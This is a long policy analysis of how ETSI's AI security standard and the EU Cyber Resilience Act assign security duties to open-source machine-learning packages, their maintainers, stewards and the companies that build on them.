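The table below applies nine requirements to a project with no employees of its own. Eight come from EN 304 223. The ninth, a notice of when security support will end, comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, which places that duty on manufacturers, the firms that market products under their own names. The ETSI standard's final principle covers the secure disposal of data and models but does not require such a notice. The end of security fixes usually matters more to a package's users than disposal does.

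One requirement concerns cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Requirement | Who could do it | What evidence would exist | Code or organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security training suited to each person's role | Each maintainer, by private study; nobody can make it compulsory | Course records, if anyone keeps them | Organisation |
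| An inventory of assets and their dependencies | Any contributor, for software; only account holders, for servers and signing keys | A public list of dependencies and a private list of accounts | Both |
| Threat modelling | Maintainers who know the design | A dated document beside the code, with later revisions | Both: the design is in the code, but people decide which attackers to defend against |
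| A record of where public training data came from | Whoever trained the model, who is seldom a package maintainer | Web addresses and collection dates | Neither: it describes the model's history |
| Security testing before release | Release engineers, using CI; outside testers, if they volunteer or someone pays | Test logs for the exact version | Code |
| Hashes for model components | A release engineer or an automatic build | Published hashes that anyone can compare with the files | Code, in the form of the released file |
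| A published policy for reporting vulnerabilities | Any maintainer can write it, but several may have to share the replies | The policy and a history of past responses | Organisation, though a small group is enough |
| A tested plan for incidents and recovery | People who hold the passwords and can respond quickly | The plan and notes from a rehearsal | Organisation |
| A notice of when security support will end | Maintainers, for each version they support | A dated statement on the project's site | Organisation, because it is a promise about future work |

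scikit-learn shows how the answers can vary even within one project. Probabl could require the maintainers it employs to take a security course, but not the others. NumFOCUS could perhaps pay for an outside test from donations, but it could not order a fix. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, could assign an employee to almost every row of the table. Its code might still be no safer than scikit-learn's.

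Open projects have an advantage where a requirement concerns the code, because an assessor can often read the tests, their results and the discussion of each change without asking permission. A company's records of the same work are usually private, so the assessor depends on what the company chooses to provide. Open projects will tend to have less evidence for the organisational requirements, partly because volunteers have little reason to keep attendance lists or minutes.

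Some of the organisational requirements protect users against attacks that code review cannot stop, which is a reason not to exempt volunteers from all of them. If an attacker steals a maintainer's password and uploads a malicious release, users need someone who can withdraw it, replace the stolen credentials and publish a warning. Two volunteers with a short written plan could do this. A training programme for all staff is harder to justify for a project run by volunteers, particularly if they are already security specialists.

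An overall pass or fail would hide these differences. A more useful assessment would give separate results for the tested version and for the people who maintain it, and name who had accepted each continuing duty. EN 304 223 has no reduced set of requirements for volunteers. The Open Source Security Foundation's baseline avoids some of the difficulty because it was written for open-source projects.

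### ETSI's advice for small groups

ETSI has tried to make the requirements manageable for small organisations. The UK Government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* includes independent developers and charities among its intended readers, and the government planned to submit it to ETSI as material for a European guide. The result, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), works through the provisions using four examples, including a small organisation that develops a language model for legal work, releases it openly and sells support agreements.

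Much of the advice for this group is practical:

- Team members train themselves with public guidance instead of attending a formal course.
- The team records its risk assessments on a wiki and uses free diagram tools for threat modelling.
- Contributors who offer training data must give its web address and collection date in a pull request template.
- The team does some security testing itself and invites outside experts from the open-source community to do more. It pays for professional testers if it can afford them.
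- The team announces changes in a public changelog and on a mailing list, with instructions for testing the version before release.

The guide states that several measures do not apply to a small organisation, including a formal risk-management framework, mandatory approval of threat models by a governance body, and the adoption of a complete supply-chain security framework. In each case ETSI removes one suggested way of meeting a provision, but the team must still meet the provision with something simpler.

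Some of the guide's other advice would still be difficult for volunteers to follow. It recommends that the group promise to respond to vulnerability reports within 48 hours, which would be hard for a lone maintainer on holiday. It recommends role-based training similar to that of a larger organisation, whose programme covers heads of security, risk officers and IT operations staff. It also suggests testing early versions in a vetted programme with confidentiality agreements, which would be awkward for a project that develops its code in public.

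The example group also has customers and an income, so it resembles a small software company more than a volunteer project. It publishes a model, and none of the four examples covers maintainers of a general-purpose package. Maintainers of scikit-learn could adopt the wiki, the changelog and the public testing, but would have to work out for themselves which provisions on training data and model behaviour apply to them.

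The guide does not settle what counts as sufficient evidence. ETSI explicitly excludes methods of verifying conformity from the guide's scope, and EN 304 223 refers readers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for these. Until an assessor and a project agree on the evidence, a wiki page might satisfy one assessor but not another.

### An audit of three AI frameworks

Vague requirements can cause problems for companies too. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) audited three government AI frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection toolkit of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, the European Commission's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. The frameworks date from 2020 to 2023.

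Five researchers read each framework independently, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if someone followed it as written. They compared their findings and discarded concerns they could not agree on. Four industry experts then checked the results. For each concern, the team rated the likelihood of a problem from one to five and its severity from one to four, and combined the two ratings into a risk score.

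The team found 136 concerns. It calculated that NIST's framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and that 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remained unresolved. ALTAI scored highest on the study's measure of exposure to attack, at 0.51. The team attributed much of the risk to insufficient guidance on implementation and to under-defined processes, where a framework omits instructions that people need to carry out a requirement securely.

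The percentages cover only the concerns this team found, so they don't measure what share of real attacks each framework would miss. The risk scores also depend on the researchers' judgement. The researchers agreed closely, with reliability scores from 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, but they could still be wrong about how likely an attack is. The study did not compare organisations that followed the frameworks with organisations that did not.

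It may be unfair to judge the ICO toolkit and ALTAI as full security standards, since neither was meant to be one. The toolkit was built to protect people's data rights and ALTAI to promote trustworthy AI. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that many organisations use the frameworks as security guides. The audit ran from May 2023 to May 2024, before ETSI published EN 304 223, so its figures should not be applied to the newer standard.

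The finding about under-defined processes is still relevant to volunteers. A company can hire a consultant to interpret an unclear requirement, while a maintainer is more likely to guess what it means or ignore it. The researchers recommend more specific and enforceable controls, but the benefit to community projects would depend on which controls became more specific. Maintainers would save time if the standard specified exactly how to publish hashes, but would find it harder to meet if it prescribed the content of annual staff training.

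### Open-source participation in drafting

Maintainers could reduce such problems by helping to write the standards. Anyone can read ETSI's 17 vertical drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act, and their comment periods closed between mid-September and mid-November 2026. CEN and CENELEC work mainly through national standards bodies, which nominate experts and collect comments from their own countries. This suits a company with a national office better than a project whose maintainers live in ten countries and have no legal entity in any of them.

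Foundations can represent projects that can't attend standards meetings themselves. The Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, also runs a working group where open-source organisations cooperate on new regulation. One message on the group's mailing list contained news of EU legislation and links to four ETSI sessions on draft vertical standards. Such messages help projects follow the process, but somebody still has to read the drafts, propose better wording and defend it in meetings.

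Taking part in writing standards takes a great deal of time. The public enquiry on the vulnerability-handling standard closed in March 2026, and the committee took until 31 July to work through the comments, according to the testing company Applus+ Laboratories. That standard is one of 41. Large manufacturers can pay employees to follow several drafts, whereas a volunteer would have to take time away from maintaining the package. Committees may therefore hear much more about how manufacturers work than about how community projects do.

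The catalogue entry for CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025) shows that the vulnerability-handling draft is written for manufacturers. The Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers, so this focus does not prove that the committee ignored open source. But a volunteer project will have to adapt the finished standard to its own way of working.

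Open-source developers also object to paying for standards. ETSI's standards, including EN 304 223, are free to download, but ISO sells its standards, and national bodies normally sell those from CEN and CENELEC. A company can treat the price as a minor expense, but a project may have hundreds of contributors who would need to read the text to discuss a change properly. Copyright can also prevent contributors from copying the requirements into a public issue tracker or an automated test.

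In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. According to the Commission's July 2026 draft, people may be able to obtain the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act by requesting access to documents. Maintainers could then read the standards without buying a copy, but would not automatically be allowed to republish them. The ruling does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary international standard, so a project would still normally have to buy that text to check itself against it.

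## Who is responsible for a project that no company owns

The Cyber Resilience Act is binding, so unlike the voluntary standards, it has to specify who owes each duty. The publisher of an open-source package may be a manufacturer, which must secure the product and usually support it for years. The publisher may instead be an open-source software steward, an organisation that supports the project without selling it and has much lighter duties, or it may have no duties under the Act.

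A publisher can determine its status under the Act by answering four questions. Is the software free and open-source as the Act defines it? Who publishes it and controls its releases? Does that person or organisation supply it commercially? If not, is the publisher a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that gives the project lasting support? An organisation has to answer these questions separately for each package, and the answers can change if it starts selling a package or stops supporting it.

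### The Act's timetable and the 2026 guidance

The Cyber Resilience Act has been in force since December 2024, but most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. The European Commission gives the 2026 and 2027 dates in its notice of 27 July 2026, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

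The guidance, numbered C(2026) 5252, explains how the Commission interprets the Act and includes 67 practical examples. The Commission consulted the public on a draft between 3 March and 13 April. The July text is final and needs no further approval, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Guidance on implementation of Cyber Resilience Act* also records it as adopted. The text had not changed by 8 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The Commission offers the official communication in all 24 EU languages.

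The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the guidance will probably influence the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products and can order corrections.

Several changes from the March draft help open-source projects or companies that release often. The Commission broadened the definition of open source, as the Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, had asked. It also clarified that a minor update does not automatically start a new five-year support period. Manufacturers that share a security fix with a component's original developers may now use established disclosure channels instead of a prescribed format.

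### Whether the package counts as open source

The Act sets two conditions. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the software, and the source code must be openly shared. A company that gives its code only to paying customers fails the second condition, even if it uses an open-source licence.

The Coalition feared that the draft would exclude some common ways of sharing code. The final guidance accepts code that is public either "upstream" (in the original project) or "downstream" (in versions that others derive from it), according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

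PyTorch, scikit-learn, vLLM and llama.cpp all meet both conditions because their code is public under permissive licences. LiteLLM's free code does too, but any enterprise features that BerriAI licenses only to its customers do not.

Software that fails this test is not automatically subject to the Act, which covers only commercial supply. But its publisher cannot be a steward or rely on the rules that treat unmonetised open-source software as non-commercial.

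### Who publishes it and controls its releases

Under the guidance, the people responsible for a package are those who publish it and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution, usually the maintainers. Contributors who have no control over releases or governance are not responsible, however much code they write. Most of the 270 people who contributed to vLLM's August 2026 release therefore have no duties under the Act.

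Permission to change a project's code does not by itself make someone responsible for the project, according to a playbook for stewards from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). For example, a PyTorch maintainer who approves changes to one part of the code does not decide when the next version is released.

This test works well for a package that one person or company runs. It is harder to apply to scikit-learn, where none of the nineteen maintainers alone has primary control.

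### When a free package counts as commercial

A manufacturer "places a product on the market" when it first supplies the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Free software can count as commercial if the publisher makes money from it in other ways. The table below combines Orrick's account of the guidance, OpenSSF's playbook, and the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law).

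| What the publisher does | Does it place the package on the market? |
|---|---|
| Charges for the software, for an enhanced edition or for ready-built files | Yes, for the version it sells |
| Gives the software away as a means of selling other products or services | Yes |
| Requires personal data for purposes such as advertising | Yes |
| Sells optional support, training or consultancy separately | No |
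| Accepts donations but gives everyone the same access | Normally not, even if donations exceed costs |
| Restricts important functions or updates to donors | Yes, because the donation works as a price |
| Receives grants, sponsorship or the paid time of other firms' engineers | Not for that reason alone |
| Is a non-profit and spends all its surplus on non-profit aims | No |

The rule on support depends on what the customer pays for. If Probabl sold training in scikit-learn, the package would remain non-commercial, since everyone could still download it for free. If Probabl sold its own edition of scikit-learn with guaranteed security fixes, it would be the manufacturer of that edition.

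Funding for development does not affect whether a package counts as a commercial product. For example, scikit-learn can receive French public money and have a maintainer on Nvidia's payroll without becoming one. A package also does not become commercial because other companies build it into their products. Those companies must make their own products comply, which includes checking the components they use.

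The Act covers software that customers download, install or otherwise run on their side, so it mostly excludes hosted services. It would therefore probably not cover Anyscale's hosted version of Ray, but it could cover an edition that customers installed on their own servers.

Many companies offer a free edition alongside a paid one. According to Orrick, the Commission treats only the paid edition as placed on the market. A company that publishes both is the manufacturer of the paid edition and has a steward's duties for the free one. If an individual publishes the free edition, the Act does not cover that edition.

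A court might not accept this split. In English, the Act defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer". OSADL's *What are "Open Source Stewards" in the scope of the CRA?* concludes from this that a steward cannot also be a manufacturer. The French version says "autre que le fabricant" ("other than *the* manufacturer"). Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, a review for the French site LinuxFr.org, points out that this would let a company be the manufacturer of one product and the steward of another, but not both for the same product.

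All the language versions have equal legal force, and neither of these two clearly supports what the Commission now allows. Fermigier notes that the Commission could also revise its guidance. If the Court of Justice rejected the split, a company with two editions might have no steward's duties for the free one, or might owe a manufacturer's duties for both.

### What manufacturers and stewards must do

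A manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, meet the Act's essential security requirements and go through a conformity assessment. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU rules. It must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

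A steward is a legal person that systematically supports the development of specific open-source products over a sustained period and ensures their viability. The software must also be "intended for commercial activities", for example because companies build it into products they sell. According to the Act's recitals, support includes hosting a project's code, managing its development platform and steering its development.

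The definition of a steward excludes individuals but does not restrict an organization's legal form or purpose, so a commercial company can qualify as well as a charity, as Fermigier points out.

Article 24 of the Act sets out the steward's duties, which grow with its involvement in the project.

| Steward's involvement | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any sustained support, even if none of it is technical | Managing a project's name and finances | Keep a documented security policy and cooperate with market surveillance authorities |
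| Provides systems for development | Running the servers that build releases | Also report severe incidents that affect those systems, and inform affected users |
| Takes part in development | Employing engineers who write and repair the code | Also report vulnerabilities in the software that attackers are actively exploiting |

An organization's reporting duties depend separately on whether it helps develop the project and whether it runs systems for it. A company that pays engineers but runs no servers for the project only has to report exploited vulnerabilities, while a foundation that runs the build servers but writes no code only has to report incidents affecting those servers.

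A steward's security policy must encourage secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. It must also encourage developers to report flaws voluntarily and share information about them with the open-source community. If an authority makes a reasoned request for the policy, the steward must provide it in a language the authority can easily understand. In OpenSSF's view, a steward mainly needs a public policy, a working process for vulnerability reports and a single point of contact.

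Stewards can adapt the policy that Article 24 requires to their own legal and organisational arrangements, which makes the article much easier for a foundation to follow than the staff training and contracts in EN 304 223. But Article 24 doesn't require a steward to guarantee that every release is secure, and a steward can't attach the CE mark to a package. A company that uses PyTorch therefore can't treat the foundation's policy as proof that PyTorch meets the Act's product requirements.

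Stewards are also exempt from administrative fines, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open source. But if the authorities find that a steward has not met its duties, they must require it to correct the problem.

### The reporting deadlines

Manufacturers must report any actively exploited vulnerability in their product and any severe incident that affects its security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A severe incident might be an attack on a company's build server that lets the attacker put malicious code into the product.

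The reports go to the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and a national incident response team through a single online platform. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) describes three steps:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification.
3. It sends a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy for the vulnerability becomes available. For a severe incident, this report is due within one month of the 72-hour notification.

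Suppose a company sells an office assistant built on vLLM. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers confirm that attackers have exploited a vLLM flaw in the product. The early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The company must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

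Thomas Murray explains that, under the guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once a prompt initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. The platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies will need to keep their own records, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. When the platform opened, staff had to enter each report manually in about twenty fields and could not attach files.

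The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before September 2026. According to Fermigier, a company has to report a flaw in an open-source component only if its product contains the vulnerable code and can run it. Micro and small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

Stewards must begin reporting on 11 December 2027, a date OpenSSF also gives. Article 14, which contains the reporting rules, already applies, but it covers only manufacturers. Stewards have reporting duties because Article 24 extends parts of Article 14 to them, and Article 71, which sets the Act's timetable, brings Article 14 forward but not Article 24.

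In the meantime, a manufacturer may trace an attack to an open-source package and ask its maintainers for help. Maintainers and stewards may also report problems voluntarily, although the platform did not support this when it opened. Under Article 15, a voluntary report cannot create new duties for the person who makes it.

### The test applied to four forms of control

The results below are unofficial interpretations. They apply the guidance to public information about each project, and an authority that could see the contracts might disagree. llama.cpp appears twice because its organisation has changed since 2023.

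| Project | Publisher | Likely result | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp as first published in 2023, if the Act had applied | Georgi Gerganov, as an individual | Outside the Act | Firm: the guidance covers individuals who publish free software |
| llama.cpp today | A team employed by Hugging Face | Hugging Face is probably the steward | Moderate: it depends on the company's role in the project |
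| scikit-learn | Nineteen maintainers acting together | Unclear, with Probabl and NumFOCUS as possible stewards | Weak: the guidance fits shared control poorly |
| PyTorch | The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | One of the foundations is probably the steward | Fairly firm, except on which legal entity has the duty |
| LiteLLM | BerriAI | Manufacturer of the paid edition and steward of the free one | Firm under the guidance, less so under the Act's wording |

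Hugging Face pays the llama.cpp team to work full-time on the project, which looks like sustained support. Because its employees write the code, the company would have to report exploited vulnerabilities as well as keep a security policy. It could become a manufacturer if it used llama.cpp to sell its hosting services, but currently anyone can run the program without buying anything from the company. Nvidia's planned purchase would not change this result if Hugging Face remained a separate company and continued its support.

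For scikit-learn, Probabl is a stronger candidate for steward than NumFOCUS because its staff work on the code, although the donations NumFOCUS manages may help keep the project viable. The sponsorship contract could change this assessment, because some sponsorship contracts make a project legally part of its sponsor. The definition does not limit a project to one steward, so both organisations might qualify.

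It is also possible that neither does. Probabl could argue that it has no authority over the maintainers it doesn't employ, and NumFOCUS could argue that it only handles money. The individual maintainers would then be outside the Act, and nobody would be legally responsible for one of the best-known packages in machine learning. That would be an odd result for a project with public funding and several corporate sponsors, but the Act doesn't clearly prevent it.

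The foundation that hosts PyTorch is the obvious candidate for its steward. OpenSSF, itself part of the Linux Foundation, discusses whether the Linux Foundation's sub-foundations can be stewards. A steward must be a legal person, so this depends on how each sub-foundation is legally organised. Most PyTorch engineers work for companies rather than the foundation, so the foundation might mainly have to report incidents on the systems it provides, and exploited vulnerabilities only if it also takes part in development.

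Meta, Nvidia and IBM all pay people who work on PyTorch or vLLM, so they might also be stewards. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental support, but the final guidance does not exempt them. A company that occasionally contributes a fix probably doesn't "ensure the viability" of the project, but one that employs several of its main developers can be less sure that it isn't a steward.

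BerriAI's position is simpler because it sells an enterprise edition of LiteLLM. The company has had to report attacks on that edition since September 2026 if it supplies the software in the EU for customers to install themselves. Its duties as steward of the free edition start in December 2027. The two editions share much of their code, so one flaw could easily affect both, and BerriAI would have little reason to run separate processes for them.

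### Packages that individuals publish

The Act leaves a gap when an individual publishes a widely used package without profiting from it. The individual isn't a manufacturer, because the supply isn't commercial, and can't be a steward, because a steward must be a legal person. In the *CRA FAQ* (2025), an unofficial draft, the Eclipse Foundation's ORC Working Group said it was still checking the position on stewards with the Commission. The final guidance places individuals' free editions outside the Act.

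One person might maintain a small package that reads model files, which ten companies include in products they sell in Europe. If attackers start exploiting a flaw in the package, each company that learns of attacks on its product must report them within 24 hours, inform its users and deal with the problem. The maintainer has no legal duty to fix the flaw, tell anyone about it or answer the companies' emails. Market surveillance authorities can order the companies to act, but the package has no steward for them to contact.

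There is a good reason to place legal duties on the companies that use a package in their products rather than on the volunteers who publish it. Volunteers gain little from commercial use of their code, and many might stop publishing if they faced such duties. The companies earn money from their products and can usually pay someone to repair or replace the package. However, they may duplicate each other's work, and people who use the package outside those products may get no fix at all.

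OpenSSF says that not every project needs a steward. That seems reasonable for a small tool with few users, but less reassuring for a package that many AI products depend on. Even then, the Act sets no level of use above which an individual must find a steward. OpenSSF advises an organisation that stops being a project's steward to tell the project and its users, so that companies at least know when this support has ended.

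A project can also move out of the gap by becoming better organised. If three volunteers set up a non-profit association to manage donations and servers, the association may become a steward, while a colleague who continues alone stays outside the Act. A steward's duties are modest and carry no fines, so they shouldn't deter many projects. Still, it is awkward that a project can take on legal duties by organising itself more carefully.

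Responsibility is less clear when several people run a project together without registering anything. In some countries, including Germany, the law can treat such a group as a partnership with rights and duties of its own. A group of maintainers could in principle count as a legal person in one member state but not in another, and the maintainers of an international project may not know which country's law applies.

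### How objections changed the Act

Open-source organisations objected strongly to the Commission's original proposal of September 2022. The proposal excluded open-source software outside commercial activity, but described commercial activity broadly enough to include charging for technical support. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned that it could become financially liable for other people's products that contained Python code, even though it earned nothing from them.

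The essay *EU CRA* describes the fear that someone who tried hard enough could classify ordinary open-source work as commercial. Companies with open-source businesses also lobbied for changes. GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024) describes the company's push for a clearer definition.

In response, legislators exempted unmonetised software and contributors who do not control a project, and clarified how funding and donations affect a project's status. They also created the role of steward, which gives foundations duties they can realistically carry out.

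These changes largely answer the Python Software Foundation's objection. A non-profit that supports a package may need a security policy and may have to report serious incidents, but it doesn't take on the duties of every company that uses the package.

The Eclipse working group published a white paper on stewards because organisations still wanted to know what the role meant in practice and which duties it carried, according to heise's *ORC Working Group publishes first whitepaper*. The Commission has since clarified who can be a steward, but not how much support an organisation must provide to qualify. Fermigier also asks who will pay maintainers for the additional work. Neither Article 24 nor the reporting rules require manufacturers to pay for help from a project.

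In June 2026, OpenSSF warned that about two-thirds of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act and unprepared for it (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*). For many individual contributors, this will have no legal consequences. But a small foundation that does not realise it is a steward could miss the December 2027 deadline for meeting its obligations.

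### Product liability and rules outside the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product causes harm. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

The Directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company can be liable for defects in the software, but the volunteer who wrote it is not liable under the Directive. The company cannot use the warranty disclaimer in the package's licence to avoid liability to an injured person. National negligence laws may still apply to volunteers in unusual cases.

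The United States has no general federal law like the Cyber Resilience Act. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the White House proposed making software companies more responsible for insecure products, but not the open-source developers whose components they use. Congress did not turn this proposal into a general liability law. For a time, federal agencies required software suppliers to attest to secure development practices, but exempted open-source software that agencies obtained for free. The White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what to ask for. The maintainers of a free package therefore have no general federal duty to report its flaws.

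Since September 2021, China has required providers of network products, including software, to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. They must report a flaw even if nobody has exploited it, whereas the EU requires reports only of flaws that are being actively exploited. Providers must also immediately notify the supplier of an affected upstream component. The rules contain no separate category like the EU's steward.

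A country's rules on reporting security flaws can affect a community project even when they do not apply to its maintainers, because they may apply to the people who find its flaws. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging package, to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts the project. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly reported the flaw to the government.

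## What companies that build on the packages must do

A company that sells a product containing a free package has obligations under the Cyber Resilience Act, even though the volunteer who published the package may have none. As the product's manufacturer, the company must show that the whole product is secure, including the parts it did not write. Security rules therefore apply indirectly to projects without an owner, through the companies that integrate them.

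Under the final guidance, the company doesn't become responsible for the package's own compliance with the Act, as Orrick explains, but it has two narrower duties under Article 13. Paragraph 5 requires due diligence to keep third-party components, including free ones, from compromising the product's security. Paragraph 6 requires the company to report any flaw it finds in a component to its maintainers and send them any fix it writes. Both duties start on 11 December 2027, and a company that ignores them risks a fine, as BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations* (2026) points out.

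### Checking a component before using it

The European Commission's March 2026 draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* describes due diligence in two steps. The company first works out what its product needs from the component. It then verifies that the component meets those needs, with more effort where the risk is higher. For example, if a product relies on a package to encrypt its connections, the company must check the encryption. It can use the package's documentation as evidence, run its own tests, or do both.

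The Act's recital 34 suggests four checks: whether the component has a CE mark, whether it receives regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it passes additional security tests. The first check isn't useful for PyTorch or scikit-learn, which have no CE mark. But a company can do the other three without the maintainers' help, because the release history, the CVE catalogue and the code are public.

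The Commission's draft treats third-party components as things a manufacturer cannot redesign. That is true of a sealed chip, but not of an open-source package such as vLLM, whose code anyone can change. A company that finds an unsafe default in such a package can switch it off, patch the code or choose another package. Under the draft, the company can't leave an unacceptable risk untreated just because a fix would cost too much.

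The company also can't simply pass the risk to its customers. Ray's maintainers expect operators to keep clusters on a controlled network. A company that sells a product containing Ray may restrict the product to trusted networks and tell customers so, but under the draft, instructions can't make up for a design that fails the Act's requirements. Turning on Ray's token authentication would be much safer than copying the maintainers' warning into the manual.

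The company must also not put a product on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Under the draft, a vulnerability is known once a prominent public database lists it. It may also be known if a researcher reports it privately, the company's own tests reveal it or reliable media report it prominently. The company then has some time to find out whether the flaw is exploitable in its product. For example, an attacker may be unable to exploit an error in PyTorch's file reader if the product loads only one built-in model.

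### Reporting flaws and sharing fixes

The duty to report upstream, meaning to a component's maintainers, has several limits. The table combines the draft with the changes in the final text, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes them.

| What the company finds | Must it tell the maintainers? |
|---|---|
| A flaw in the component, in the version it uses | Yes, through the project's own reporting channel if there is one |
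| A flaw that arises only from the way its own code uses the component | No, though the Commission encourages it to pass on anything it learns about the component |
| A flaw that it can confirm the maintainers already know about | No |
| A flaw in a component that nobody maintains any more | No |
| A flaw in its own fork, a separate copy for which it no longer takes new versions or fixes from the original project | No |

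A company that keeps a local copy of a package still has this duty if it regularly updates the copy from the original project, because the draft treats it as still relying on that project.

Having to share fixes is a bigger change for AI packages than having to report flaws. The permissive licences of PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp let a company modify the code and keep its changes private, but Article 13(6) requires it to share security fixes to a component. The draft suggests sending the fix as a pull request, under a licence the project can use and in line with the project's guidelines. The maintainers may reject the fix or solve the problem differently, and the company doesn't have to use their version.

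### An example: a flaw beneath an inference server

Suppose a firm starts selling an office assistant in January 2028. Customers install it on their own servers and can load models of their choice. The product contains vLLM, which runs on PyTorch. In March, one of the firm's testers finds that a malformed model file can corrupt memory in PyTorch's file reader.

The firm should have begun its work well before the launch. Customers may download models from strangers, so the firm's risk assessment should cover malicious model files. Its technical documentation should record the versions of both vLLM and PyTorch, since the firm ships both, along with the loading options it chose and how the product handled malicious files in tests.

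The firm first confirms that the flaw is in the PyTorch version it ships and not in its own code. It then reports the flaw privately through PyTorch's security channel. The Act doesn't require a separate report to vLLM's maintainers, since the flaw isn't in their code. But vLLM's users are exposed too, so the firm could sensibly ask PyTorch's maintainers when to tell vLLM's maintainers.

A company that builds on PyTorch must protect its customers from a flaw in PyTorch's file reader without waiting for PyTorch to fix it. If the company patches the file reader, it must send the patch to PyTorch. If it instead blocks customers' own models until PyTorch releases a fix, it probably has no code that it must share. Either way, it must document the flaw and deliver a security update.

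Once the update is available, the firm must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do, according to the text of Annex I on cyberresilienceact.eu. In justified cases it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. But other companies' products may contain the same PyTorch code, and publishing early would tell attackers about a flaw those products still have. The firm should therefore agree on a date with PyTorch's maintainers. The final guidance supports this by directing companies to follow a project's disclosure process, particularly where early publication would increase the danger.

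So far the firm has nothing to report to the authorities, because nobody has attacked the product. If evidence on a customer's server shows that an attacker has used such a file, the firm has 24 hours to send the early warning. According to Addleshaw Goddard, attacks on someone else's product don't trigger this duty, though the firm may report them voluntarily.

### What the firm cannot demand of volunteers

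PyTorch has paid engineers who can respond to a report like this. If the flaw were in a small package with one volunteer maintainer, the firm would have the same duties but might get no reply. The firm can ask the volunteer for help or offer to pay for it, but Article 13 gives the firm no right to a signed security statement, an audit, a promise of five years' support or an answer by a set date.

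If the volunteer doesn't accept the patch, the firm has to maintain it. For as long as the firm supports the product, someone there must check that the patch still works each time the package changes. This gives companies a practical reason to get fixes accepted upstream, and it may influence them more than the threat of a fine.

Standards could still encourage firms to ask too much of open-source projects. A draft of EN 40000-1-2, the European standard on managing product risks, included a sample security agreement between a manufacturer and its suppliers. Neag, in *Preserving Open Source Sustainability While Advancing Cybersecurity Compliance*, objects that the sample makes open-source "suppliers" responsible for tasks such as verifying vulnerabilities, although they have signed no contract and aren't selling anything. The draft describes the sample as "mainly applicable in a business-to-business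 context", which Neag considers too vague. A cautious compliance department might well send the agreement to every open-source project its company uses.

Neag, who advises OpenSSF on EU policy, would rather have companies rely on information that tools can read automatically, such as component lists and OpenSSF's own security ratings. OpenSSF has an interest in the use of its ratings, but companies can collect such data without writing to a maintainer, as they would have to with a questionnaire.

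### Security attestations under Article 25

Article 25 of the Act offers another way to reduce duplicate checks. It allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing open-source packages and issuing security attestations, which are formal statements of how far a package meets the Act's requirements. Many manufacturers could then use the same attestation in their due diligence.

The Act leaves most of the design open:

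- **Who could issue one.** The package's developers, its users or other third parties could carry out the assessment, under the text in Springlex's *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software*.
- **What it would cover.** An attestation could address all of the Act's essential requirements or only some of them. It would support a manufacturer's own assessment but not replace it.
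- **Who would pay.** Recital 21 allows developers, integrators, users and public administrations to start or finance an attestation.
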